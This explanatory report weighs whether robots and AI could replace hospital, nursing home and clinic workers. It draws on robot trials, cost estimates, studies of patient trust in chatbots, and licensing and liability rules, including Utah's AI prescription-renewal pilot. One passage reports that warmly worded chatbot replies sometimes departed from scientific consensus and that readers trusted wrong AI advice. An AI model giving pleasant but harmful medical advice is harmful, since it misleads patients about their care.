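In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One DeepMind model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran.

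The same month, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test of household and light industrial tasks in simulation. Each language model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart.

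GPT-6.2 Astra also controlled a real two-armed robot in a test by the robotics company XDOF, which repeated each of 16 tasks 30 times. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts.

The table adds some of DeepMind's laboratory results from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

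| Task | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting metal brackets | Car factories | 96% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | Laboratory | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | Laboratory | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Laboratory | 52% |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher | Simulation, all models | 5 in 90 |
| Putting laundry in a washing machine | Simulation, all models | None |

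The previous DeepMind model had scored zero on both the toolbox and the dustpan, so these abilities are very new. But robots succeed most often with rigid parts in a prepared place. None of these tasks involves touching a person, who is softer than a toolbox and much heavier than a load of laundry, and who may move.

### Robots that help carers and robots that touch patients

Most robots in hospitals and nursing homes today leave bodily care to people. Moxi, a wheeled robot from Diligent Robotics, carries medicines and supplies around American hospitals, which saves nurses some walking. Lifting machines take the strain off an aide's back, but somebody has to position the patient and work the controls. These machines can still affect staffing, since one aide with a good machine may manage a transfer that used to take two.

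Robots that handle people by themselves are mostly still at the demonstration stage. In February 2025 Reuters described AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, rolling a man from his back onto his side, as aides do to change a nappy or prevent bed sores. Its developers hoped to put it to use around 2030.

Home robots are designed to do less. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid meant for chores such as tidying and folding laundry. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, an employee can steer it remotely, so a person may still do some of the work. In care homes, even robots used for entertainment can require staff. A writer for the Taipei Times (2026) watched the humanoid Pepper lead an exercise class in Japan while a human handler did the same movements beside it.

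### Autonomous surgery

Robots have gone further in surgery than in bathing patients, at least in experiments. In ordinary robotic surgery, a surgeon moves the instruments from a console. But in 2022 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had sewn together the cut ends of the intestine in four live pigs with little human help, and that its stitches were more even than surgeons' stitches.

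In 2025, a team led from the same university went further with a robot that learned from videos of surgeons. On eight gallbladders from dead pigs, the robot carried out 17 steps of a gallbladder removal, such as clipping and cutting the duct. It succeeded every time without human help, though it was slower than an expert surgeon.

An operating room is in some ways an easier setting for a robot than a bathroom, because the patient is anaesthetised and still, the lights are bright, and a surgeon is nearby. Dead tissue is even easier to work on because it doesn't bleed or move with the breath. Eight successes are also too few to reveal much about rare failures. Even a robot that failed in 30% of operations would have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all eight.

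### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on robots and care jobs comes from Japan, where the government has subsidised care robots for more than a decade because nursing homes can't find enough staff. Officials expect a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied 857 nursing homes in 2017. About a quarter had a robot. Monitoring systems, which alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls, were the most common type, found in 15% of homes. Only 8% had machines for lifting people. Subsidies usually covered half the price, up to about $1,000, so many of these robots were far simpler than a humanoid.

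Eggleston and colleagues compared homes across prefectures, some of which planned to subsidise many more robots per home than others. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because well-run homes may both buy robots and keep their staff. The prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, so if homes in the generous prefectures had more robots and also more staff, the robots were probably the reason.

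By this method, having a robot led to 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. Managers were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff, although the fall in turnover was small enough to be due to chance.

The size of the staffing effect is hard to believe. A simple comparison found only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with robots. Revenue also grew no faster in those homes, so it isn't clear how they would have paid for so many extra workers. All of the growth was in "non-regular" staff, who often work part time. The survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced five full-time workers with ten half-time ones would appear to have grown. The study is much better evidence that these robots didn't cause large staff cuts than that they created a lot of work.

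*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre behind the study, presents flexible contracts as a way to reduce stress and burnout. These contracts also come with fewer benefits, so robots may have helped keep the occupation human-staffed while making the average job in it less secure.

A separate study by the same economists, using surveys from 2020 and 2022, found a smaller effect. Doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 people per home, according to a summary from the Cato Institute. Homes with more robots also lost fewer workers, used restraints less often and had fewer bed sores. But homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move around by themselves, had more falls. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston also report in *Robots and Labor in Nursing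 Homes* that care workers moved towards "human touch" tasks as robots took over parts of other tasks. This study's findings are only correlations, and good managers could account for some of them.

The ethnographer James Wright, whose work Ross Clennett (2024) quotes, watched the robots in use and found that they did not save labour, because staff had to fetch, clean and start them, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them during use and put them away. Vogt and Koenig, who visited Japanese facilities in 2019, concluded that ordinary information technology saved carers more time than robots did, for example by speeding up record-keeping.

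The surveys and the fieldwork may both be right, because "robot" covers very different machines. A bed sensor can save a night worker a round of the corridor, while fetching a lifting robot may take longer than the lift itself. The extra work robots create could be one reason homes that use them didn't cut staff.

### What a robot would cost

Even a robot that did the work perfectly would have to compete with low-paid workers. The median American home health or personal care aide earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

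The first row is for a robot assumed to cost $60,000 and work 2,000 hours a year for three years, or $10 an hour. A supervisor paid $30 an hour is assumed to watch three robots, which adds another $10. The second row uses the price of at least 10 million yen, or about $67,000, that AIREC's developers expected to charge. The third uses NEO's price of $20,000, although NEO can't do an aide's job. The last column gives the cost of doing an hour of an aide's work if the robot takes twice as long as the aide.

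| Robot's price | Robots per supervisor | Cost per hour of use | Cost if each task takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 3 | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| $67,000 | 3 | $21.17 | $42.33 |
| $20,000 | 3 | $13.33 | $26.67 |
| $20,000 | 10 | $6.33 | $12.67 |
| $60,000 | 1 | $40.00 | $80.00 |

The robot in the first row costs $20 an hour, 16% more than the aide's wage. If payroll taxes and benefits add a fifth to that wage, the two cost about the same. But speed and supervision matter more than the price of the machine. A robot that takes twice as long as an aide costs more than twice the aide's wage for the same work. At that speed, even a $20,000 robot costs less than an aide only if one supervisor can watch many robots at once, which would be difficult while they are bathing people.

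The hourly cost also depends on how many hours the robot works. A robot that lives with one client and helps for two hours a day works only 730 hours a year, so the $60,000 machine would cost about $27 an hour, not counting supervision. A nursing home could run the same robot day and night. At 6,000 hours a year, it would cost $3.33 an hour if it still lasted three years.

The table leaves out repairs, electricity and software, and at present software could cost more than everything else combined. Playground reports that, on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model succeeds about once in ten attempts, and that each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, including the failed attempts. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs roughly $12, while an aide earns 86 cents in that time. Even if the model never failed, the cost of its computing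 would have to fall to about one-thirteenth of its current level to match the aide's wage, unless a smaller model could do the job.

Robot prices could fall quickly. News Arena India reports that Chinese companies are already mass-producing cheaper robots. Aides are also numerous enough that automating their work would repay a large investment, unlike violin makers, whose trade is protected by its small size.

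### How soon robots could do an aide's work

Recent progress gives some support to people who expect capable general-purpose robots soon. Playground found that the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the past three months, after rising from 17% to 25% over the previous year. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, names slow responses and lower reliability as the main weaknesses of robots run by language models, and suggests that both can be overcome.

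Brooks, the best-known sceptic, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoids won't learn dexterity by watching videos, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and videos don't record what those sensors detect. The success of robots that use only cameras counts against this, although those robots were handling things like peanut butter, not people, who can bruise. Brooks also warns that a full-sized walking humanoid could injure people if it fell. He advises staying at least three metres away, which is too far for the robot to bathe someone.

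Playground's projections roughly show how far apart the two sides are. If the pace since September holds for a year, the best system would go from finishing one in ten of the hardest tasks to nine in ten. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would reach only about one in four. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) would rise 81-fold in the first case and about threefold in the second.

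A robot that succeeds nine times in ten is still far from reliable enough to lift people. If the same rates of improvement continued, the system would succeed 9,999 times in 10,000 after about two and a half years at the fast rate and more than ten years at the slow one. Either trend could change, and Playground, which evaluates robot models for companies, measured how the robots handled objects, not patients. The calculation also covers only reliability. Manufacturers would still have to show that the robots were safe around frail people and build enough of them to matter in an occupation with over four million workers.

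A robot that can bathe a stranger in an ordinary house therefore seems more likely to be ten or more years away than three, even if recent progress continues for a while. Nursing homes could start using robots sooner for narrower jobs, such as turning people who can't move, if residents accept the machines. The rooms there are alike, a robot can work through the night, and an aide is down the corridor if something goes wrong.

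## Whether patients trust and prefer human carers

A nursing home could buy a robot that safely turns people in bed and then find that residents won't let it touch them. If enough patients refused machines, human workers would keep health jobs that machines could do. It is hard to find out whether patients would refuse, partly because patients and researchers use the word "trust" for at least four different things.

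### Four things people mean by trust

A woman who asks about a lump in her breast wants the answer to be right. She may also wonder whether whoever answers is acting in her interest or discouraging a scan to save an insurer money. If the answer is wrong, she may want someone to hold responsible. And she may want another person with her when she hears the answer.

Doubts about competence should fade as AI proves itself, provided people hear about the results. Accuracy is much weaker evidence that a system serves the patient's interests, because an insurer's software could be extremely good at finding reasons to refuse a scan. Independent audits and years of fair treatment might reassure people on that point. A machine has no medical licence to lose, but a law could make its manufacturer pay for mistakes, and some patients might accept that instead. The wish for human company would fade only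 if people came to value it less, because no improvement turns a machine into a person.

If patients only want a human to be responsible for their care, much less work stays with humans than if they want human company. Suppose a doctor's appointment takes 20 minutes, and software takes over everything except a two-minute check and a signature. A doctor still answers for the result, but the clinic needs only a tenth as much of its doctors' time. A patient who wants company would also want the doctor there for much of the other 18 minutes.

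### Early experiments on medical AI

In a series of experiments, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019, *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*) found that people were less willing to use an automated medical provider than a human one, and would pay less for it. They attributed this mainly to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case. According to NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, the resistance disappeared when a physician added their own input. It's hard to say why, because a doctor's involvement could reassure people about both competence and responsibility.

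In most of these experiments, participants either heard that the human and the computer were equally accurate or couldn't compare them. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) looked again at the three in which the computer sometimes did better. These involved screening for skin cancer, judging how urgent an emergency was, and implanting a pacemaker. Answers above 4 on a seven-point scale meant preferring the computer. Answers averaged between 4.6 and 5.3 when the computer was slightly better than the human, and between 5.5 and 6.0 when it was much better.

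In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) said they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. On that reading, automation is a drawback, like a long drive to the clinic, and a better record can outweigh it. But participants were given accuracy figures and had no reason to doubt them, whereas real patients seldom know how often their doctor is right, let alone how often a chatbot is.

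### Chatbots that seem kinder than doctors

In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors reply. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each answer preferred ChatGPT's to the doctors' 79% of the time, as the Qualcomm Institute's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice* reports. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic and only 4.6% of the doctors', according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. Four years before the study, a review commissioned by the British government had called empathy and compassion essential human skills that AI could not replicate.

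The doctors were answering strangers for free, and ChatGPT wrote much longer replies, so the comparison was a poor test of bedside manner. Still, most later studies had similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024. AI scored higher on empathy in 13 of them, and human dermatologists scored higher in the other two. AI's average lead was about two points on a ten-point scale.

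One of the 15 studies is relevant to medical secretaries because it used 2,164 questions that outpatients in China had asked at a hospital's reception. Raters found the AI's answers more empathetic than the reception nurses' answers, but a human expert was checking the AI's answers and blocking unsafe ones.

In all of the studies, raters judged only written text, so their ratings didn't reflect a nurse's tone of voice or hand on a shoulder. None of the raters had asked the questions themselves, and 14 of the studies used measures of empathy that the researchers had devised themselves. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, argue that researchers shouldn't equate kind wording with clinical empathy, which involves caring for somebody over time and taking responsibility for what happens.

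Kind wording can also make bad advice harder to notice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that replies with higher empathy ratings sometimes agreed less with scientific consensus and had more potential to cause harm. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that 300 people who read medical advice without knowing who had written it trusted AI's advice more than doctors', even when the AI's advice was wrong. Patients may therefore stop doubting AI's competence before it is accurate enough to rely on, and jobs that depend on those doubts could be automated too soon.

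### What changes when people know AI wrote the answer

Outside an experiment, patients often know whether they are dealing with a person. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 questions from the Ayers study and varied both who actually wrote the reply and who readers believed wrote it. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and gave ratings from 1 to 5.

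| Real author | Rating | Readers told a doctor wrote it | Readers told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | Empathy | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Chatbot | Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Doctor | Trust | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Labelling a reply as a chatbot's lowered its trust score by 0.36, whether a chatbot or a doctor had written it. But with the same label, the chatbot's replies scored 0.82 higher than the doctors', so readers still trusted the chatbot's replies more when both were labelled honestly.

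Ruben and colleagues also had assistants, who didn't know AI was involved, rate the replies on a three-point scale. The doctors' replies scored 2.42 for seeming rushed and the chatbot's scored 1.11, the largest difference they found. This suggests that part of the chatbot's lead comes from having unlimited time. A clinic could also give its doctors or nurses more time if it spent AI's savings that way.

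The study's researchers recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed attention checks, including a question about who had supposedly written the reply. The groups told that a chatbot wrote it ended up half as large as the others. Unless the researchers planned this, many people in those groups must have failed the checks, and those who remained may have been unusual, so the results call for caution.

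Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of labelling replies as human or AI by using only replies written by AI. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received a reply labelled as coming from either a person or AI. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. That makes sense, because people can more easily believe that AI understands their problem than that it shares their grief.

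People also penalised human replies that they suspected AI had helped to write. Doctors may face the same suspicion. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged a doctor described as using AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, or described with no mention of AI. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when the doctor used it only for administration, and 3.15 when the doctor used it to choose treatments. Patients can avoid doctors who use AI only while some doctors don't, so they will lose that option if nearly all doctors use AI to write their notes.

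*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) is one of the experiments that seem to contradict Rubin and colleagues, but it made a different comparison. Rubin and colleagues compared the same AI text under two labels, while this study compared AI's text with people's. Its 556 participants read replies from AI and from humans, some of them trained crisis responders, and found AI more compassionate even when they knew who had written what. As in the table above, the AI label lowers ratings, but the AI's writing raises them by more.

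### Choosing a person anyway

People can rate AI highly and still not choose it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four experiments in which people chose whether a human or an AI would respond to a situation, then received a real reply from the source they had picked. The last column is on a seven-point scale.

| Participants and situations | Chose a human | People who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings |
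|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults, imagined situations | 57% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 196 students, the same situations | 58% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 195 students, human replies selected for quality | 62% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults, situations from their own lives | 58% | 26% | 0.26 |

In each experiment, participants preferred human responders but rated the AI's replies higher. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two experiments, which helps explain why AI did so well there. When the human replies were good, participants rated the AI's only slightly higher, and AI had no reliable advantage in how connected readers felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

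For jobs, people's choices matter more than their ratings, and the choices showed only a mild preference for humans. When both were free, people picked the human about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That preference might not hold when a therapist charges $150 and a chatbot costs almost nothing. But the humans here were strangers who wrote one paragraph, and someone who has seen the same therapist for two years might have a far stronger preference.

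The best sign that people will give something up to deal with a person comes from Rubin's experiments. Participants were willing to wait longer for a reply they believed was human rather than get an immediate one from AI, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*. Waiting is a sacrifice, although a small one for somebody filling in a survey at home.

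Some people seem to get much of what they want from a machine while knowing its limits. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants felt that chatbots understood and helped them, though they didn't believe the chatbots cared. One liked having something that would listen with "no pressure, no judgment". When someone feels ashamed or embarrassed, having no person there may even be an advantage.

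### What people say and what they do

Patients seem much more hostile to AI in surveys than in their behaviour. The Church Times reported that only 45% of Americans in a 2025 survey thought AI should play any part in supporting mental health, and 73% wanted it to play none in advising people about their faith. Yet the company behind Wysa, a digital therapist chatbot, says more than 117,000 patients have used it across 31 of the NHS's talking-therapy services. Alain and colleagues' count of Claude conversations from two months around the start of 2025 implies that roughly 100,000 involved health practitioners' tasks, though some of those users were professionals.

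These facts conflict less than they seem to. People who answer a survey question about what AI "should" do are setting a policy for everyone, while someone who can't sleep at 3 a.m. just wants help. Most people who type a symptom into a chatbot also aren't choosing it over a doctor. In the open answers to a survey on chatbots for chronic illness, *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, 22 people said the software helped them make sense of symptoms before they sought professional help, and 23 said it should never replace a professional diagnosis.

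User numbers show that people accept AI as an extra or when they have nothing else, but not how many would give up a doctor they already have. To learn that, researchers would need to offer patients a choice between AI and a doctor at realistic prices, as Imas proposes to do with conjoint analysis.

Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that American adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI if it performed better, if the Food and Drug Administration had approved it, and if a clinician was present. Better performance bears on competence, and official approval may also help persuade people that the system isn't working against them. The clinician's presence could matter for any of the four reasons. A hospital that wanted to reassure patients at the lowest cost would need to know which, because having a clinician sign a form costs much less than having one at the bedside.

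### What trials of AI therapy mean for psychotherapists

In the trial by Heinz and colleagues, the chatbot Therabot eased depression. Participants rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist, and they kept using it, for more than six hours each on average. These results suggest that human company matters less in therapy than many therapists believe.

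That is about 640 hours of conversation for the 106 people with access. A therapist who holds 25 one-hour sessions a week would need six months to provide as many. Staff also spent time checking the chatbot's messages, but one person can do this for many clients at once.

The trial did not compare the AI with human therapists. It also probably attracted few people who dislike the idea of AI therapy, so the high ratings come from those most open to it. The results are probably worst for therapists whose clients have mild depression or anxiety and would be satisfied with structured exercises and encouragement at any hour. Clients who are in danger, or who come to therapy because their relationships keep going wrong, have more reason to want a human therapist. Therapists could lose many of the first group and still be fully booked for years, because so many people can't get therapy at all.

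### Jobs that Americans would refuse to automate

Some people object to AI in a job however well it performs. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Each participant judged a sample of the occupations twice, once with AI as it was and once imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The researchers also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits.

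Americans supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI available at the time and 58% with better, cheaper AI. They still resisted automating the other 42%, but had strong moral objections to automating only about 12% of occupations, according to Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026). Their resistance to automating the remaining 30% or so might soften with experience, since they didn't think it deeply wrong.

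Therapists, childcare workers and clergy are among the jobs people consider off limits to AI. School psychologists fall in what Friis and Riley call a "moral friction zone", where AI could do much of the work but the public rejects it. People object least to automating the work of clerks and data entry keyers, so they would probably object little to automating that of medical secretaries and coders. The protected jobs often involve caregiving and emotional labour, which suggests that many Americans would also object to automating the work of home health aides and nurses. Radiologists do less of both, and the experiments on skin cancer screening suggest that patients would accept a machine in radiology if it were clearly more accurate.

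A moral objection differs from all four kinds of trust because the person who objects need not be the patient. Someone who would never see a therapist may still think it wrong for a machine to treat a neighbour's depression. Such objections do little to protect human carers' jobs in a market, where the neighbour decides, but could protect them strongly through politics, where everyone votes. Some American states have already restricted AI therapy by law. But nobody in the survey was paying for care or waiting for it, and people can more easily oppose AI care when they don't need care themselves.

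### Whether the relationship itself improves health

Insurers and governments pay for most care, and they are more willing to pay for better health than for pleasant company. If a relationship with a human carer makes patients healthier, there is a medical reason to employ one, but if patients only enjoy the company, they may have to pay for the carer themselves.

Randomised trials have found small but significant health benefits when clinicians have better relationships with their patients. Because the trials assigned patients to different kinds of care at random, the relationship probably caused the improvement. Most observational studies in one systematic review also linked continuity of care (seeing the same clinician over time) to lower death rates. That link is harder to interpret because a loss of continuity may worsen health, but serious illness may also disrupt continuity, since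 seriously ill people are sent from one specialist to another.

Neither kind of study compared people with machines. The trials compared a warmer or more attentive clinician with an ordinary one, and a chatbot might supply some of the same attention. Continuity may help because a doctor who has known a patient for ten years notices when the patient has lost weight or stopped joking. Software with ten years of records would also detect the weight loss, and it might detect the change in joking if the patient talked to it often enough.

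Rubin and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of a human sender from the effect of the wording. Their participants felt better after reading the same kind of reply when they thought a person had sent it. The effect was on mood after a brief exchange, which is weak evidence that human carers would lower blood pressure or prevent deaths. But care is also supposed to relieve pain and anxiety, and patients' feelings about a carer could plausibly affect both. A trial that gave patients equally good care from either a nurse or a machine, and followed their health for a year, would be much more informative.

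A carer's sense of responsibility may itself affect a patient's health. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* argues that patients need an identifiable professional who is accountable for advice that calls for clinical judgement, however kindly a system phrases it. A nurse who will see a patient again has a reason to worry about earlier mistakes. A company could build follow-up into its software, but it would have to decide that this was worth the money.

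### Who minds most

The experiments by Wenger and colleagues don't suggest that younger people are more willing to accept a machine. Given the same imagined situations, 25% of adults with an average age of 37 mostly chose AI, compared with 16% of students with an average age of 19. This isn't good evidence that older people like AI more, because the adults regularly took part in online studies and may have been unusually comfortable with software. Most of the evidence also comes from healthy adults under 60, while the people who will need the most help with bathing and dressing are in their eighties. How they feel about text written by a chatbot is also weak evidence of how they would feel about being bathed or dressed by a robot.

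Dong (2026), in *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, found that fear of AI varies by both country and occupation, in a pattern that a psychological model can predict. The survey of jobs Americans would refuse to automate may therefore be a poor guide to attitudes in Japan or Kenya, even if the same technology is available there.

Access to a doctor probably matters more than trust or preference. Howcroft and colleagues point out that online health forums attract people who are desperate or can't get timely care, and much of the research on chatbots' empathy uses questions from such forums. Patients with a trusted family doctor compare a chatbot with that doctor, but patients facing a four-month wait compare it with getting no care in the meantime. Many patients could therefore choose a chatbot without thinking it better than a person. They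 might still have preferred a nurse or a therapist, but that preference creates jobs only if somebody pays for human care.

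## How licensing, liability and payment rules keep people in health jobs

Some rules keep people in health care jobs regardless of what patients prefer. Almost everywhere in the United States, a patient willing to let a chatbot renew his blood pressure prescription still needs a licensed human to authorise it. The number of jobs such a rule protects depends on what it requires. A hospital that must have one nurse for every five patients has to employ many nurses, but a clinic that needs only a doctor's signature may need very few doctors.

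### What each kind of rule protects

State licensing laws reserve acts such as diagnosing and prescribing for people with approved training. Radiologists, primary care physicians, registered nurses and psychotherapists need a licence, but medical coders and secretaries don't, so a clinic can give their work to software without asking a licensing board. Home health aides are in between. They need at least 75 hours of training to work for an agency that Medicare pays, but any relative may do the same work unpaid.

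A licence limits who may do the work but doesn't cap how much of it one person may take on. Adam Oskowitz co-founded Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that he expects AI to let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today.

The FDA reviews much of the software that diagnoses or treats patients. A 2016 law exempts some software that only advises a clinician, provided the clinician can check the reasons for the advice. Software that reads medical images doesn't qualify. Companies that make other kinds of software have a commercial reason to leave the final decision to a doctor, even one who rarely departs from the software's advice, because doing so can help them avoid FDA review.

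The FDA doesn't always require a doctor, though. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician having to interpret the result. A clinic employee takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye doctor or recommends another test in a year. In a trial of about 900 people, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without. The FDA has since authorised competing products, and Medicare pays for the test. But IDx-DR checks only for diabetic eye disease, and an eye doctor still treats the patients it refers.

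Malpractice law keeps people in health jobs less directly. A doctor who follows bad advice from software may have to answer for it in court, so a clinic has a reason to have someone check the software even where no other rule requires it. That reason is stronger when insurance costs more. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a prescription renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If one automated renewal in 100,000 led to a $500,000 payout, insurance would cost at least $5 a renewal, more than the patient pays. If such payouts were ten times rarer, insurance might cost little more than 50 cents a renewal, much less than the $5 cost of two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour.

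A company can also try to disclaim liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) called for removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants developers to be responsible for what they build, hospitals for how they use it, and physicians for judgements they can meaningfully make. If courts followed that principle, doctors who were only nominally responsible for a system would bear less of the risk, and clinics would have less reason to pay them to check it.

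Payment rules protect radiologists because Medicare and Medicaid require them to make the final reading. For home health aides, payment rules may matter more than licensing. Medicaid pays for much of the country's home care, mostly by the hour or visit, and federal law requires states to record electronically who provided the care and when it began and ended. Under such rules, an agency could not simply send a robot and bill for an aide's visit. Because payment depends on hours worked, these rules protect the number of aides better than requiring a doctor's signature protects the number of doctors.

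Minimum staffing rules protect headcount most directly. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on ordinary medical and surgical wards. A ward with 30 patients therefore needs six nurses at all hours, or about 29 full-time nurses if each works 1,800 hours a year. If AI halved the time nurses spent on charts, the ward would still need all 29. It could manage with fewer only if patients went home sooner or received more of their care elsewhere.

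Few American nurses have that protection, and governments can take it away. In 2024 federal officials adopted a rule that would have required nursing homes to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts in a home with 100 residents. Nursing homes objected that they couldn't find the staff. A court blocked the main requirements, Congress postponed them, and officials repealed them at the end of 2025.

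Union contracts can protect jobs or duties, but each binds one employer and eventually expires. Nurses who went on strike at several large New York hospitals in January 2026 included safeguards on AI among their demands. A ban on layoffs protects headcount until the contract ends, while a right to overrule the software protects only the nurse's judgement. Psychotherapists in private practice have no employer to bargain with, so union contracts don't protect them.

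### One prescription renewal

Suppose a woman has taken the same blood pressure tablets for three years and her prescription has run out. She needs a renewal, which is a new authorisation, rather than a refill, which her doctor has already approved. Utah's officials often call both "refills". Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them, and each state decides who qualifies.

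| Step | Who usually does it | Whether the law requires a person | Doctronic's service in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the request | Medical secretary or pharmacy staff | No | Chatbot |
| Asking about side effects and checking past prescriptions | Nurse, doctor or sometimes nobody | Not as a separate step | Chatbot, using a national pharmacy database |
| Authorising the renewal | Doctor or another licensed prescriber | Yes | A doctor at first, and later the AI under a doctor's name |
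| Checking and dispensing the drug | Pharmacist | Yes | Pharmacist |

The law thus allows the secretary's part of the job to be automated but protects the doctor's and the pharmacist's. Pharmacists sometimes don't need the prescriber's approval. In Utah, they may dispense an emergency refill of a drug the patient already takes, either for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. Most other states have a similar rule for when the pharmacist can't reach the prescriber.

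How much a patient loses without a doctor at the third step depends on what doctors do there now. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state to suspend the pilot in April, wrote that every refill requires reassessment because a dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Utah's AI office replied in its memorandum that covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, though it admitted that there are no precise national figures. Both could be right, since the board was describing good practice and the office ordinary practice. The office also conceded that up-to-date records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

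The pilot replaces the doctor's review of renewals in stages. Utah won't let Doctronic move a group of medicines to the second stage until a physician has reviewed 250 renewals in that group and the company has met its performance targets. After that, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist. Dinsmore reports that physicians would then check a random sample of about 10% of renewals.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 prescription renewals a year, of which 500 are complicated and take a doctor ten minutes each, while the rest take two minutes each. Reviewing all of them takes 400 hours. If the AI refers the complicated ones to a doctor, who also checks a tenth of the others, the work takes 115 hours. This cuts the doctor's work by nearly three quarters, although a doctor's name is still on all 10,000 prescriptions.

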